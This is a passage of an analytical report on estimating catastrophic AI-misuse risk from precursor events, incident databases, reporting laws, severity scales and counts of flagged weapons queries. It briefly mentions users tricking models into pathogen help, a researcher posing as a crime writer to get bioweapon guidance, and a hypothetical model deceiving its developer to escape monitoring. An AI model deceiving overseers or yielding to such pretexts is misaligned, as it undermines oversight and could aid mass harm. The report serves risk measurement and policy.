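| 2007 | 0 | 1 in 14.8 million |

By this measure, flying was no safer in 1999 than in 1995, and the low death toll was luck. The weighted figures also vary much less from year to year, though that does not prove they are accurate. They depend on how analysts group the incidents. From 1994 to 2007, US airports had 199 runway incidents in the most serious category and 1,449 in the next two. A runway collision killed everyone aboard one commercial plane. If analysts assign that loss only to the most serious category, each incident in it gets a weight of 1/199. If they spread the loss evenly over all the incidents in the three categories, each gets 1/1,648, about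 an eighth as much.

Midair collisions were even harder to assess because scheduled US aircraft had 65 critical near collisions between 1994 and 2008 but no actual ones, so the historical average would give each near collision a weight of zero. Barnett thought a zero risk implausible but also saw serious problems in choosing a positive number. In January 2025 an airliner collided with an army helicopter near Washington, killing 67 people. As with the ricin plots, the chance that a near collision becomes a catastrophe has to be estimated from other evidence.

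### A test based on shared barriers

The examples suggest that a small event is informative about a catastrophe if some of the barriers that normally prevent that catastrophe failed during the event. To decide which events to use, an analyst chooses one kind of catastrophe, lists the barriers against it, and checks which of them failed in each event.

Suppose a plant has three independent barriers, any one of which can prevent an explosion, and each fails 10% of the time. If an event defeats one barrier, there is a 1 in 100 chance that the other two would also have failed, and if it defeats two, the chance that the third would have failed rises to 1 in 10. A slip on the stairs defeats none of the barriers, so even 1,000 slips add nothing to the estimated risk of an explosion.

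A roof fall in an empty part of a mine passes the test, because the roof supports failed and only the absence of people prevented a death. Yorio and Moore note that 16,445 of their near misses were falls from a mine's roof or working face that could easily have killed someone. The vapour releases at Texas City pass for the same reason. A strained back would count in an injury rate but does not pass the test.

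Bad management plausibly weakens every barrier at once, as defenders of Heinrich could argue, so even unrelated accidents may carry some information. This might explain why disabling injuries predicted deaths in mines. But the most common injuries there predicted nothing once the analysis controlled for hours worked and other accidents, so any such effect is too weak to replace evidence about specific barriers. To look for the features that distinguish events that ended badly from those that did not, *Contrast-Set Mining of Aircraft Accidents and Incidents* (Nazeri, Barbara and colleagues, 2008) compared a US accident database with four incident databases.

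Analysts also have to choose which step in the sequence leading to an accident to count. Paté-Cornell (2004), in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, describes such a choice for the tiles that protected the space shuttle from heat as it returned to Earth. In 1990 she and a colleague used weakly bonded tiles as the precursor and estimated that tile failure would destroy a shuttle about once in 1,000 flights. A NASA contractor later counted tiles lost in flight instead. Only one tile had come off in 68 flights, and the estimate fell to one in 3,000. After two more tiles came off, the estimate rose back to about one in 1,000.

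A lost tile is closer to disaster than a weakly bonded one, but one or three lost tiles are too few to give a stable rate. Weakly bonded tiles provided more data but required more assumptions about what would happen next. Even a well-chosen precursor can miss part of the danger. The shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003 after insulating foam hit the edge of its left wing. The 1990 study had identified the foam as a hazard, but it mostly left out the material that covered that edge.

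Informative events can also create false confidence. According to an article for Engineers Ireland, foam had struck shuttles on earlier flights, and NASA came to treat the damage as a maintenance issue because each shuttle had returned safely. The safe returns were evidence that the barriers could withstand those strikes, but they did not show that the same barriers would withstand a larger piece of foam.

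For AI misuse, the test excludes fraud records from any estimate of biological attacks, because the main barrier to a scam is the victim's suspicion. If a user tricks a model into giving detailed help with a pathogen, they have defeated a safeguard that a biological attacker might also face, although they may lack the attacker's aims and skills. Whether a record is relevant also depends on which catastrophe is being estimated. A break-in at a small company's network provides little evidence about biological weapons, but it is relevant to the risk of a large attack on hospitals if the hospitals rely on the same defences.

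## Records of AI misuse and the measure of exposure

To judge whether an event shares barriers with a catastrophe, an analyst needs to know how far the event got and what stopped it. Few records of AI misuse contain that information. News databases, AI companies, courts, insurers and the police keep records for different purposes, so one record might describe a single scam, a network of accounts or a trend that a journalist reported.

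### What one row means

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) separates harm events from near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. Most precursors to a catastrophe could have caused harm on that scale but did not, so a large record that omits near misses may be less useful than a small one that includes them.

| Record | What one row is | Who reports | Near misses | Severity |
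|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | An alleged harm or near harm involving AI | Volunteers, mostly from news stories | Yes | For some entries |
| OECD monitor | A cluster of news stories about one event | Software that scans the news | Yes, as "hazards" | Type of harm |
| MIT tracker | An entry in the AI Incident Database | A language model classifies existing entries | Yes | Scores from 1 to 5 |
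| Company threat reports | A campaign or group of banned accounts | The AI company | Yes | Sometimes |
| Lawsuit database | A civil suit | Plaintiffs | Rarely | As alleged |
| Insurance claims | A loss under a policy | Policyholders | No | In money |
| FBI complaints | A complaint about an internet crime | Mostly victims | If the target complains | In money |

Human editors review submissions to the AI Incident Database, one of the two main news databases. The other, a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses language models to sort news stories. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* reports 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD monitor. In the AI Incident Database, 123 named contributors supplied 84% of the submissions, so its coverage depends heavily on what a small group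 of people reads.

The totals in the OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database are not counts of separate harms. The *Pragmatic classification framework* searched both for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. In the OECD monitor, US matches rose from eight in 2024 to 77 in 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, only one individual case remained in 2024 and three in 2025. Duplicates are common because the monitor groups stories in four-day windows, so a later story about the same case can become a new incident. In the AI Incident Database, matches undercounted the harms. They rose from two to 12, while the estimated number of harms rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, because two of the new entries described widespread patterns.

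Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged these two databases with a third, the AIAAIC Repository, and found 9,001 separate incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. They matched 1,901 of them to US securities filings by the companies involved. The companies had reported fewer than 2%. This figure shows how little an analyst can learn from the filings. It does not measure how much the companies tell regulators, because securities law only requires them to disclose what matters to investors.

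The MIT tracker adds the severity scores that the AI Incident Database lacks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* page describes a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) for each of ten types of harm. These scores could supply the horizontal axis of a frequency-severity curve, but people disagree about them. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two experts scored the same ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several language models agreed with the experts' final consensus at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other, though that is a low standard.

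Company threat reports give the most detail about attackers. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of banned accounts that probably originated in China. It covers who ran them, what they asked ChatGPT to do and how little attention their posts received. Failed campaigns like these rarely reach the news. But the report omits the number of accounts and of similar campaigns that OpenAI chose not to publish, so an analyst cannot calculate a rate from it.

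Lawsuits and insurance claims involve close examination of the harm, but both are poor sources on attackers. George Washington University's lawsuit database focuses on civil cases, many of them about copyright or defamation, so a bomb plotter's criminal trial would fall outside that focus. Insurers know the size of each loss they pay, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* finds that most of their exposure to AI comes from policies that neither mention nor exclude it, so a claim may not show that AI was involved. The study recommends that insurers build a shared incident database.

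The FBI's complaint figures are the largest record of losses to AI-related fraud. In 2025 its Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints, with reported losses totaling $20.877 billion. It also published separate figures for AI for the first time. AI-related fraud accounted for 22,364 complaints (2.2%) and $893 million in losses (4.3%), as reported in PPC Land's *AI linked fraud costs Americans 893 million FBI reports for 2025*.

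In these figures, the FBI uses "AI related" as an extra label, available only after someone has selected a crime type, such as investment fraud. A victim who never realises that a scammer cloned a relative's voice will not mention AI, while another may wrongly blame it. The FBI has said that the AI figures may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Investment scams account for $632 million, or 71%, of the AI-related losses, compared with 41% of all losses. The larger average loss in AI-related complaints may therefore be due more to the type of scam than to AI.

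### What the law requires companies to report

Mandatory reports could fill some of these gaps, but the new AI laws mostly apply only after serious harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the laws' definitions.

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that results in death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Reports are due within 2 days for infrastructure disruption, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for anything else.

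California's SB 53 covers developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that define it), or their theft or alteration, if this results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
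- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, adopts California's definition. The table applies the three laws to some hypothetical events.

| Event | EU AI Act | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
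|---|---|---|
| A user tricks a model into giving detailed help with a pathogen, and the company bans the user | No | No |
| Police arrest plotters who planned an attack with a chatbot | No | No |
| Thieves copy a model's weights, but nobody suffers an injury | No | No |
| A model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, without causing harm | No | Yes, if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
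| An attacker with AI help kills three people | Possibly | Probably not, because the harm is not catastrophic |

None of the three laws would cover the first three events, the misuse precursors. The theft may be the most serious omission, because thieves with a copy of the weights could run the model without the company's monitoring. The only trigger that does not require harm concerns deception by the model, so misuse by a person does not meet it. US nuclear operators, by contrast, must report failures of safety functions even when no damage follows.

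Wei and Heim also list China and South Korea among the jurisdictions with mandatory reporting for general-purpose AI. China requires companies to report "illegal content" to the government, which is a much broader trigger but a poor indicator of danger. Outside analysts may never see the reports, because companies send them to public authorities and neither the EU nor California requires anyone to publish them individually.

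### Why a rate needs exposure

Even a complete list of incidents would not show whether AI was becoming more dangerous. The number of incidents in a database is a product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × share of incidents recorded

Exposure is the amount of activity in which incidents could have occurred, such as miles driven or messages sent. If a database lists 100 incidents one year and 200 the next, people may have used AI twice as much, each use may have become twice as dangerous, or journalists may have covered twice as large a share of the incidents.

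Driverless cars are a rare case where analysts can check a news database against better data. California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database never listed more than four incidents in a month, while companies reported as many as 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.12, too weak to distinguish from zero. The database listed nothing in 54% of months, although companies reported at least one collision in every month.

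Part of the mismatch may arise because the database also includes crashes of Teslas under human supervision and a few incidents outside California. But driverless cars get a lot of press coverage, and if news reports track their collisions this poorly, they are unlikely to track misuse that attackers try to hide.

Abraham and colleagues also used the mileage data to calculate incidents per million miles. Between December 2020 and November 2024, this rate appeared to fall while the number of incidents stayed roughly flat. The fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so the data are also consistent with no change in the rate.

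Misuse has no measure of exposure comparable to a car's odometer reading. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues used as their measure the number of stars that programmers had given eight tools on the software site GitHub. Stars show interest in a tool, not how many people used it to deceive anyone. The *Pragmatic classification framework* could not classify the trend for either cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers do not declare their activity and failed attacks go unreported.

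An estimate of exposure can also look more informative than it is. Researchers used the same framework to estimate that US conversations in which people sought support about suicide or self-harm rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while harmful responses rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. By these estimates, the share of harmful responses fell from 60% to 33%. But the researchers calculated the number of harmful responses by multiplying the number of conversations by failure rates based on OpenAI's tests of its own models, so the share is just an average of those failure rates. The conclusion that chatbots became safer per conversation depends on OpenAI's tests and on the assumption that other companies' chatbots behaved the same way.

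### An index of incidents per unit of use

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* attempts a broader measure. It combines four series into an incident index and five into a usage index, with 2023 set to 1 in both.

| Incident index | Usage index |
|---|---|
| Generative AI entries in the AI Incident Database | Monthly users of Google's Gemini |
| OpenAI's moderation figures and child-safety reports | Weekly users of ChatGPT |
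| Anthropic's account bans and child-safety reports | Daily messages to ChatGPT |
| Lawsuits over generative AI | Tokens (pieces of text or other data) processed by AI models |
| | Business spending on AI models, counted twice |

By 2025 the incident index had risen to 3.77 and the usage index to 19.26. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.196, so incidents per unit of use had fallen to about 20% of their 2023 level.

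To test how much the result depends on any one series, the study recalculated the ratio nine times, leaving out a different series each time. The ratio fell in every version. It ended at 11% without ChatGPT's weekly users and at 31% without the AI Incident Database. The study then left out each possible pair of series in turn, and the ratio fell in 35 of 36 versions.

The exception left out both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, so the incident index contained only the companies' own figures. That index rose to 146 times its 2023 level, which implies incidents per unit of use rose more than sevenfold. The study attributes the jump partly to missing data. The companies' only usable figure for 2023 was OpenAI's count of child-safety reports, and growth from a small starting number can look enormous.

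This exception is only one in 36, but it is particularly important for misuse because company systems detect attempts that never reach the news or the courts. The main index of 3.77 cannot be a simple average of the four series, because two of them average 146. The study must therefore have handled the gaps in the company data differently in the main index, so the 20% figure depends on how it filled those gaps as well as on which series it included.

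Comparisons between individual series vary just as widely. Entries in the AI Incident Database roughly doubled from 2023 to 2025 while business spending on AI models grew 25-fold, so the ratio of entries to spending fell to 9% of its starting level. OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so that ratio fell only to about 88%. The second comparison covers just one year, but it is the only one that uses two figures from the same company. The moderation figures also depend on how hard OpenAI looks for violations, a problem that affects all counts of bans and flagged queries.

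The incident index mixes harms that occurred, attempts that companies blocked and allegations in court, so a copyright suit and a banned account both raise it. The usage index mixes people, messages, computation and money. Token counts can multiply without any new activity because newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The study calls the incident index a very noisy signal and claims only that usage is growing much faster than incidents. The evidence supports that claim but does not show whether the worst incidents are becoming more severe.

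Total usage is also the wrong denominator for estimating catastrophes, unless the number of attackers grows in proportion to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has 1 million users in 2023 and 100 of them attempt a serious attack. By 2025 it has 19 million users and 380 attackers. Attackers per user have fallen to 20% of their earlier level, as in the index, because most of the new users are office workers and students. But there are 3.8 times as many attackers, and if each is as likely as before to cause a catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes is also 3.8 times as high.

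### The minimum record

An analyst who can influence how a company or government collects data should ask for at least six pieces of information about each event.

| Field | What to enter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Date | When the event happened and, separately, when someone reported it | 3 March; reported 20 August |
| Actor type | The attacker's aims, skills and resources | Experienced criminal group seeking a ransom |
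| AI contribution | What AI did, and whether the attacker could have managed without it | Wrote deceptive emails; the group had done this before without AI |
| Furthest step reached | The last barrier that failed and the one that held | Entered a hospital's network but could not reach its backups |
| Harm | Deaths, injuries, money lost and services disrupted, each in its own unit | Two days of cancelled appointments |
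| How detected | Who or what noticed the event | Hospital staff saw unusual logins |

Existing records often lack a reliable date. Allmendinger and colleagues had no date for the start of the harm in 865 of their 1,901 matched incidents, so they used the date of the database entry. For driverless cars, the average delay between an incident and its report was 170 days. Such delays can make the most recent months look safer than they were.

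The actor field needs a clear definition too. For one incident, the AI Incident Database lists hackers as "deployers" of an AI system alongside Meta, the company whose system they exploited. An analyst who relied on that label would put the hackers and Meta in the same category.

Each record should describe AI's contribution more specifically than the FBI's label, which covers both a scam that depended on a cloned voice and one in which AI corrected the spelling. Without this detail, an analyst can estimate how often attackers use AI but not how much it changes their chance of success.

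Precursor analysis requires a record of how far each incident progressed, because the conditional probability of catastrophe depends on which barriers remain. "Attempted cyberattack" could describe an email that nobody opened or an intruder who needed only one more password to reach a hospital's backups. Threat reports sometimes include this information in their narrative, but an analyst has to extract it case by case.

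Recording how each event was detected helps analysts distinguish a change in misuse from a change in monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38% of incidents. If a company with a similar share stopped accepting reports from users, its incident count could fall by more than a third with no improvement in safety. This information also gives analysts a starting point for estimating how many events went unnoticed.

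Record keepers must also decide in advance what counts as one event. If a group opens 50 accounts to pursue one plot, they should record one attempt for the precursor estimate and note the number of accounts in the same row. Counting each account separately would count the plot 50 times and inflate the estimated frequency of catastrophe.

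## Putting fraud losses, cyber damage and deaths on one severity scale

Analysts need a common unit to put deaths, stolen money and cancelled operations on one frequency-severity curve. They may want to pool these harms because a curve for any one type of harm has so few events at its severe end. Thousands of frauds and a handful of poisonings give far more data than the poisonings alone, but someone has to decide how large a fraud must be to count the same as a death.

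Three hypothetical events show how much that decision matters. In a fraud, criminals use a cloned voice to persuade a company to send them $20 million. A ransomware attack costs a hospital $30 million and delays treatment, killing two patients who would each have lived another 10 years. A poisoner causes no significant financial loss but kills five people who would each have lived another 40 years.

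### Deaths in money

Governments compare deaths with money when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. They use the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), with values updated in March 2026, uses $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. At $14.2 million a life, the poisoning comes to $71 million and the ransomware attack to $58.4 million, so both are larger than the fraud.

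Other official methods would give different answers. Bojke, Costa-Font and colleagues base their values for World Health Organization member states on national income per person, so the same poisoning would count for less in a poorer country. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's manual for appraising public spending, defines social value as value to UK residents, which would exclude deaths abroad if applied strictly. For a curve of worldwide events, the simplest choice is to give every life the same value, in the prices of a single year.

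### Years of healthy life

Health economists often measure harm in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is one lost year of healthy life. A death counts as the number of years the person would otherwise have lived, and an illness counts as its length multiplied by a weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death). Ten years with a condition weighted 0.2 therefore count as two DALYs.

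The ransomware deaths come to 20 DALYs and the poisoning deaths to 200, a ratio of ten, but the ratio is only 2.5 when measured by the value of a statistical life. DALYs give more weight to deaths at younger ages, and US regulators have disagreed about whether age should matter. The Consumer Product Safety Commission stopped valuing a child's life at twice an adult's in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. The commission's notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites an economist who saw no sound reason for the doubling.

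The fraud scores zero DALYs because nobody lost any health. To include it, an analyst needs a dollar value for a life year. Spreading $14.2 million over 40 years gives $355,000 a year, so the $20 million fraud equals 56 DALYs. A DALY scale that includes financial losses therefore needs the same kind of exchange rate as the money scale.

### Ordered levels

Ordered levels, such as the MIT tracker's severity scores, seem to avoid exchange rates between types of harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now scores 13 types, up from ten. MIT FutureTech published thresholds for a ten-category version in a survey of experts. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* has similar bands, which officials use to score plausible worst cases, not past events.

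| Level | Deaths, MIT | Financial loss, MIT | Deaths, UK | Economic cost, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | under $10,000 | 1 to 8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | none, but serious injuries | $10,000 to $1 million | 9 to 40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million | 41 to 200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 100 to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | 201 to 1,000 | billions |
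| 5 | over 1 million | $100 billion or more | over 1,000 | tens of billions |

The 2026 register appears to keep the UK bands. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes a level 3 cyberattack in that edition as causing up to 200 deaths and costing hundreds of millions of pounds.

Both scales implicitly put a monetary value on a death, which an analyst can find by dividing the smallest financial loss in a level by the smallest number of deaths. On the MIT scale, the value is $1 million per death at levels 3 and 4 but $100,000 at level 5. On the UK scale, it rises from about £1 million at level 1 to about £10 million at level 5. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), which introduced the tracker's scale, does not claim that a level means the same thing for different harms. But MIT FutureTech told its experts to use the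 highest level that any type of harm reached, and that rule works only if levels are comparable across types of harm.

The next table rates the three invented events on each scale. The UK column uses only deaths and direct cost, and shows the higher of the two levels.

| Event | $14.2 million a life | $1.42 million a life | DALYs, deaths only | DALYs, money included | MIT level | UK level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
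| Fraud | $20 million | $20 million | 0 | 56 | 3 | 2 |
| Hospital ransomware | $58.4 million | $32.8 million | 20 | 105 | 3 | 2 |
| Poisoning | $71 million | $7.1 million | 200 | 200 | 3 | 1 |

The poisoning is the most severe of the three events if each death is counted at the full value of a life, and the least severe if each is counted at a tenth of that value. The MIT scale does not distinguish between the three events, and the UK scale ranks the fraud above five deaths. In practice, the UK government would not score the fraud in its register at all, because it treats fraud as a "chronic" risk and assesses it separately.

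### Turning levels into numbers

In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) argue for ranking incidents by severity instead of giving them numerical scores, because such scores are often arbitrary and curators rate the same incident differently. A ranking can help a regulator decide which harms to deal with first, but it can't support an extrapolation, which depends on the distances between severity levels.

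The same incident counts on the MIT scale can imply different tail exponents, depending on which thresholds the analyst uses. (The tail exponent is the number a in the rule that the frequency of events of size x or more falls as x^(−a), so a smaller a means a heavier tail.) Suppose that a tenth of all incidents at level 4 or above reach level 5. The threshold for deaths rises 10,000-fold between those levels, from 100 to 1 million, so a tenfold fall in frequency implies an exponent of 0.25. The threshold for financial losses rises only 1,000-fold, from $100 million to $100 billion, which implies an exponent of 0.33. If the analyst assumes that level 5 starts at $10 billion, because the scale has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, the exponent becomes 0.5.

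Rating errors matter most at the top of the scale. Mylius estimates from spot checks that about 20% of incidents may have a rating one or two points away from a human's. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 incidents belong at level 4 or above, and that the software wrongly moves 2% of the other 990 up to that level. About 20 false entries would join the ten real ones, so two-thirds of the incidents rated level 4 or above would be mistakes. Missing ratings cause a similar problem. On an older scale, the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, 16 incidents have an unclear or unknown severity and only six count as severe.

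The top UK level has no upper limit, so an attack that kills 1,001 people and a pandemic that kills a million receive the same score. Anyone estimating the tail should therefore keep the original number of deaths or dollars next to the level.

### What the exchange rate does to the tail

Suppose that attacks killing at least D people happen C × D^(−a) times a year, and that the analyst values each death at v dollars. A loss of x dollars then corresponds to x/v deaths, so losses of at least x dollars have a yearly frequency of

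C × (x/v)^(−a) = C × v^a × x^(−a)

The exponent on x is still a, so the tail is as heavy as before. But the frequency at any fixed dollar amount is proportional to v^a. With an exponent of 1.4, a tenfold increase in the value of a life multiplies that frequency by 10^1.4, or about 25.

A $1 billion threshold, for example, means about 70 deaths at $14.2 million a life and 704 deaths at $1.42 million. If attacks that kill at least 70 people happen once a year, attacks that kill at least 704 happen about once in 25 years, so an analyst who reports only the frequency of "billion-dollar attacks" could give either answer. Even the rise in the US value from $9.1 million to $14.2 million would multiply the frequency of billion-dollar attacks by 1.9. Valuing each death at the figure for its own year could therefore create an upward trend when the number of deaths had not changed.

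The exponent stays the same only if the conversion multiplies every loss by the same constant. In pooled data, a higher value of life increases the losses from deadly events but not from frauds. In an invented example, frauds of at least $100 million happen ten times a year and have an exponent of 1.8. Deadly attacks of at least $100 million, at $14.2 million a life, happen once a year and have an exponent of 1.4. The frequency of frauds falls faster as losses grow, so deadly attacks become more frequent than frauds above about $32 billion. At $1.42 million a life, the crossover moves to $100 trillion, roughly what the world economy produces in a year. Frauds would then dominate the pooled curve at every plausible loss, and the exponent fitted to it would contain almost no information about deadly attacks.

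### When small losses make one large event

The FBI received 22,364 complaints about AI-related fraud in 2025, with losses totaling $893 million. If a life is valued at $14.2 million, that total is equivalent to 63 deaths. On the MIT scale, the average loss of about $40,000 is at level 2, while a single loss of $893 million would be at level 4, the same level as attacks that kill at least 100 people.

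The total is a fair measure of a year's harm, but it is not a single extreme event. A curve built from the complaints should contain 22,364 entries, nearly all of them small. Counting the total as one event would create a catastrophe that never happened and remove the evidence of how often small frauds occur. The MIT tracker rates individual incidents for this reason, so it leaves out harm that builds up across many events. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) likewise limits its five-level scale to sudden events and uses a different method for continuous harms.

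Small losses do form one large event when they share a cause. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, show the difference with a model of insured losses from AI agents. If failures are independent, the average loss per customer becomes more predictable as the number of customers grows. If all the customers can suffer the same failure at once, the variance of that average never falls below a floor of approximately

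q × (1 − q) × (S − I)²

where q is the chance of a shared failure, S is the average loss when one happens, and I is the average loss when it doesn't. Suppose 10,000 companies each lose an average of $10,000 a year to separate failures, for a total of about $100 million. There is also a 1% chance each year that a faulty model update costs every company $1 million, or $10 billion in all. The average loss then has a standard deviation of about $98,500 per company, and adding more companies won't reduce it. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a shared failure of this kind could affect many businesses.

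Analysts should add up losses from the same faulty update, compromised supplier or criminal campaign and enter the total as one event. This is difficult with complaint data, because a gang that defrauds 500 people may appear as 500 unrelated complaints. A severity curve built from those complaints would then understate how much damage one group can do.

### Indirect losses and aversion to mass deaths

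Direct damage may be a small part of the cost of a catastrophe. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that an event that does about $100 billion in direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of economic output if it caused a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew coverage. That is a multiplier of at least 20. A $20 million fraud would have no such effect, so the multiplier probably grows with the size of the event.

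If the multiplier that converts direct loss to total loss grows with the size of the event, total losses have a heavier tail than direct losses. When total loss rises as direct loss to the power k, a tail exponent of a for direct losses becomes a/k for total losses. With k = 1.2, an exponent of 1.4 falls to about 1.17, so a tenfold larger loss is about a fifteenth as frequent, rather than a twenty-fifth. An analyst who leaves out indirect losses will make the tail too thin, but one who includes them has to guess k from very few large events. It is safer to fit direct losses first and show the effect of several multipliers separately.

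Many people also consider one attack that kills 1,000 people worse than 1,000 attacks that each kill one. Multiplying deaths by a fixed value of life gives both the same total severity. Raising the number of deaths to a power above 1 would reflect this view and change the exponent in the same way as indirect losses, but the curve would then mix a forecast with a moral judgement. A regulator can instead apply that judgement when it sets limits on how often attacks may occur. If it allows 0.01 attacks a year that kill at least 1,000 people, it could allow only 0.0001 a year that kill at least 10,000, making the limit 100 times lower for 10 times as many deaths.

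### When to keep separate curves

The most basic objection to a common scale is that no amount of stolen money is equivalent to a death. Defenders can reply that anyone with a limited budget for safeguards already trades fraud losses against deaths, and that an explicit conversion rate makes the trade visible. That is a good argument for converting harms when choosing between safeguards, but not for converting them before estimating how often each kind occurs. Another problem is that the value of a statistical life is based on payments for small reductions in risk, so it is weak evidence of what a society would give up to avoid losing a large part of its population.

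Separate curves are better when the decision concerns only one kind of harm, as with a legal limit on deaths. They are also better when the harms have different causes or exponents, or when a plausible change in the exchange rate would reverse the conclusion. All of these conditions apply to AI-assisted fraud and biological attacks. The hospital ransomware attack would then appear on two curves, as a $30 million loss and as two deaths. It would be counted twice only if someone added the frequencies from the two curves together.

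An insurer, however, pays every claim in money, so it can pool the three events by valuing each death at the compensation it would owe, which may be very different from $14.2 million.

Separate curves leave very little data on deaths. The invented events supply only two points for the deaths curve. Pooling would add the fraud as a third point, but its position relative to the other two would depend on the exchange rate between dollars and deaths, not on evidence about how often attacks kill people.

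## What counts of refused and flagged weapons queries measure

Few AI-assisted attacks have a death toll that can be plotted on a severity curve, but AI companies have records of many requests for help with weapons. A flagged query is one that a reviewer or a classifier (an automated system that looks for forbidden content) marked as a possible violation. Flagging is separate from refusal, since a model may answer a query that staff flag weeks later, or refuse one that nobody ever reviews. With Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, there is a third outcome, in which the classifier flags the query and a less capable model answers it.

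Most people who send flagged weapons queries are not trying to build a weapon, so the thousands of queries in these records cannot each be counted as a precursor.

### What goes into the count

The number of flagged queries that a company confirms in a year is a product of five factors:

confirmed flags = users × share who ask × queries per asker × share of queries flagged × share of flags confirmed on review

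"Ask" here covers any question that resembles a request for help with a weapon. The table gives invented values for two years.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 500 million | 1 billion |
| Share who ask | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Queries per asker | 4 | 6 |
| Share of queries flagged | 50% | 25% |
| Share of flags confirmed on review | 10% | 20% |
| Confirmed flags | 10,000 | 30,000 |

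Confirmed flags triple, although people are no more likely to ask about weapons than before. The company has twice as many users, they hold longer conversations, and a narrower classifier sends reviewers fewer false alarms.

Changes to a classifier can affect these counts more than changes in what users ask. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, then rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that, in testing, the update cut the number of biology queries passed to a weaker model by about 85%. The count of blocked biology queries would fall sharply that month even if users asked the same questions. In cybersecurity the count rose because a new classifier flags harmless coding requests more often, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*.

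The number of refusals also depends on the model. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a test in which three Claude models screened biological sequences, some from toxins and some harmless. Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 83% of the toxins and 38% of the harmless sequences. Opus 4.8 refused 76% and 7%, and Haiku 4.5 refused none of either. In a batch of 1,000 sequences with ten toxins, those rates imply about 380 refusals from Sonnet 5, about 75 from Opus 4.8 and none from Haiku 4.5. A company that moved its users from Sonnet 5 to Opus 4.8 would see refusals on such a batch fall by about four-fifths, with almost no change in the number of toxins refused.

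A count of flagged queries depends on the company's review rules and on the stage of review at which the flags are counted. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes several stages. Automated systems flag a conversation, and trained staff read it in context and may dismiss the flag or ban the user. Staff pass a small number of cases to a deeper investigation, and the company contacts the police only when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. The count at the first stage may be thousands of times larger than the count at the last.

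### The people who ask

People bring up violence with ChatGPT for many reasons. OpenAI mentions questions about the news, expressions of fear or anger, fiction, history and politics. Fable 5's first biology classifier also caught questions from patients trying to understand their lab results and students learning basic biology. A question about poison might come from a crime novelist, a parent whose child has swallowed something, or a person considering suicide, who needs urgent help but is not planning a mass-casualty attack.

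Some of the most alarming queries come from people testing the safeguards. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, sometimes poses as a crime writer or an ethicist to see what chatbots will reveal. In 2023, according to MIT Media Lab's *A.I. bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, he asked ChatGPT for help assembling a pathogen that could cause mass death. He put the unassembled components in test tubes, and a colleague took them to a White House meeting on biological risks. A reviewer who saw only the conversation could easily have mistaken this demonstration for a serious plot.

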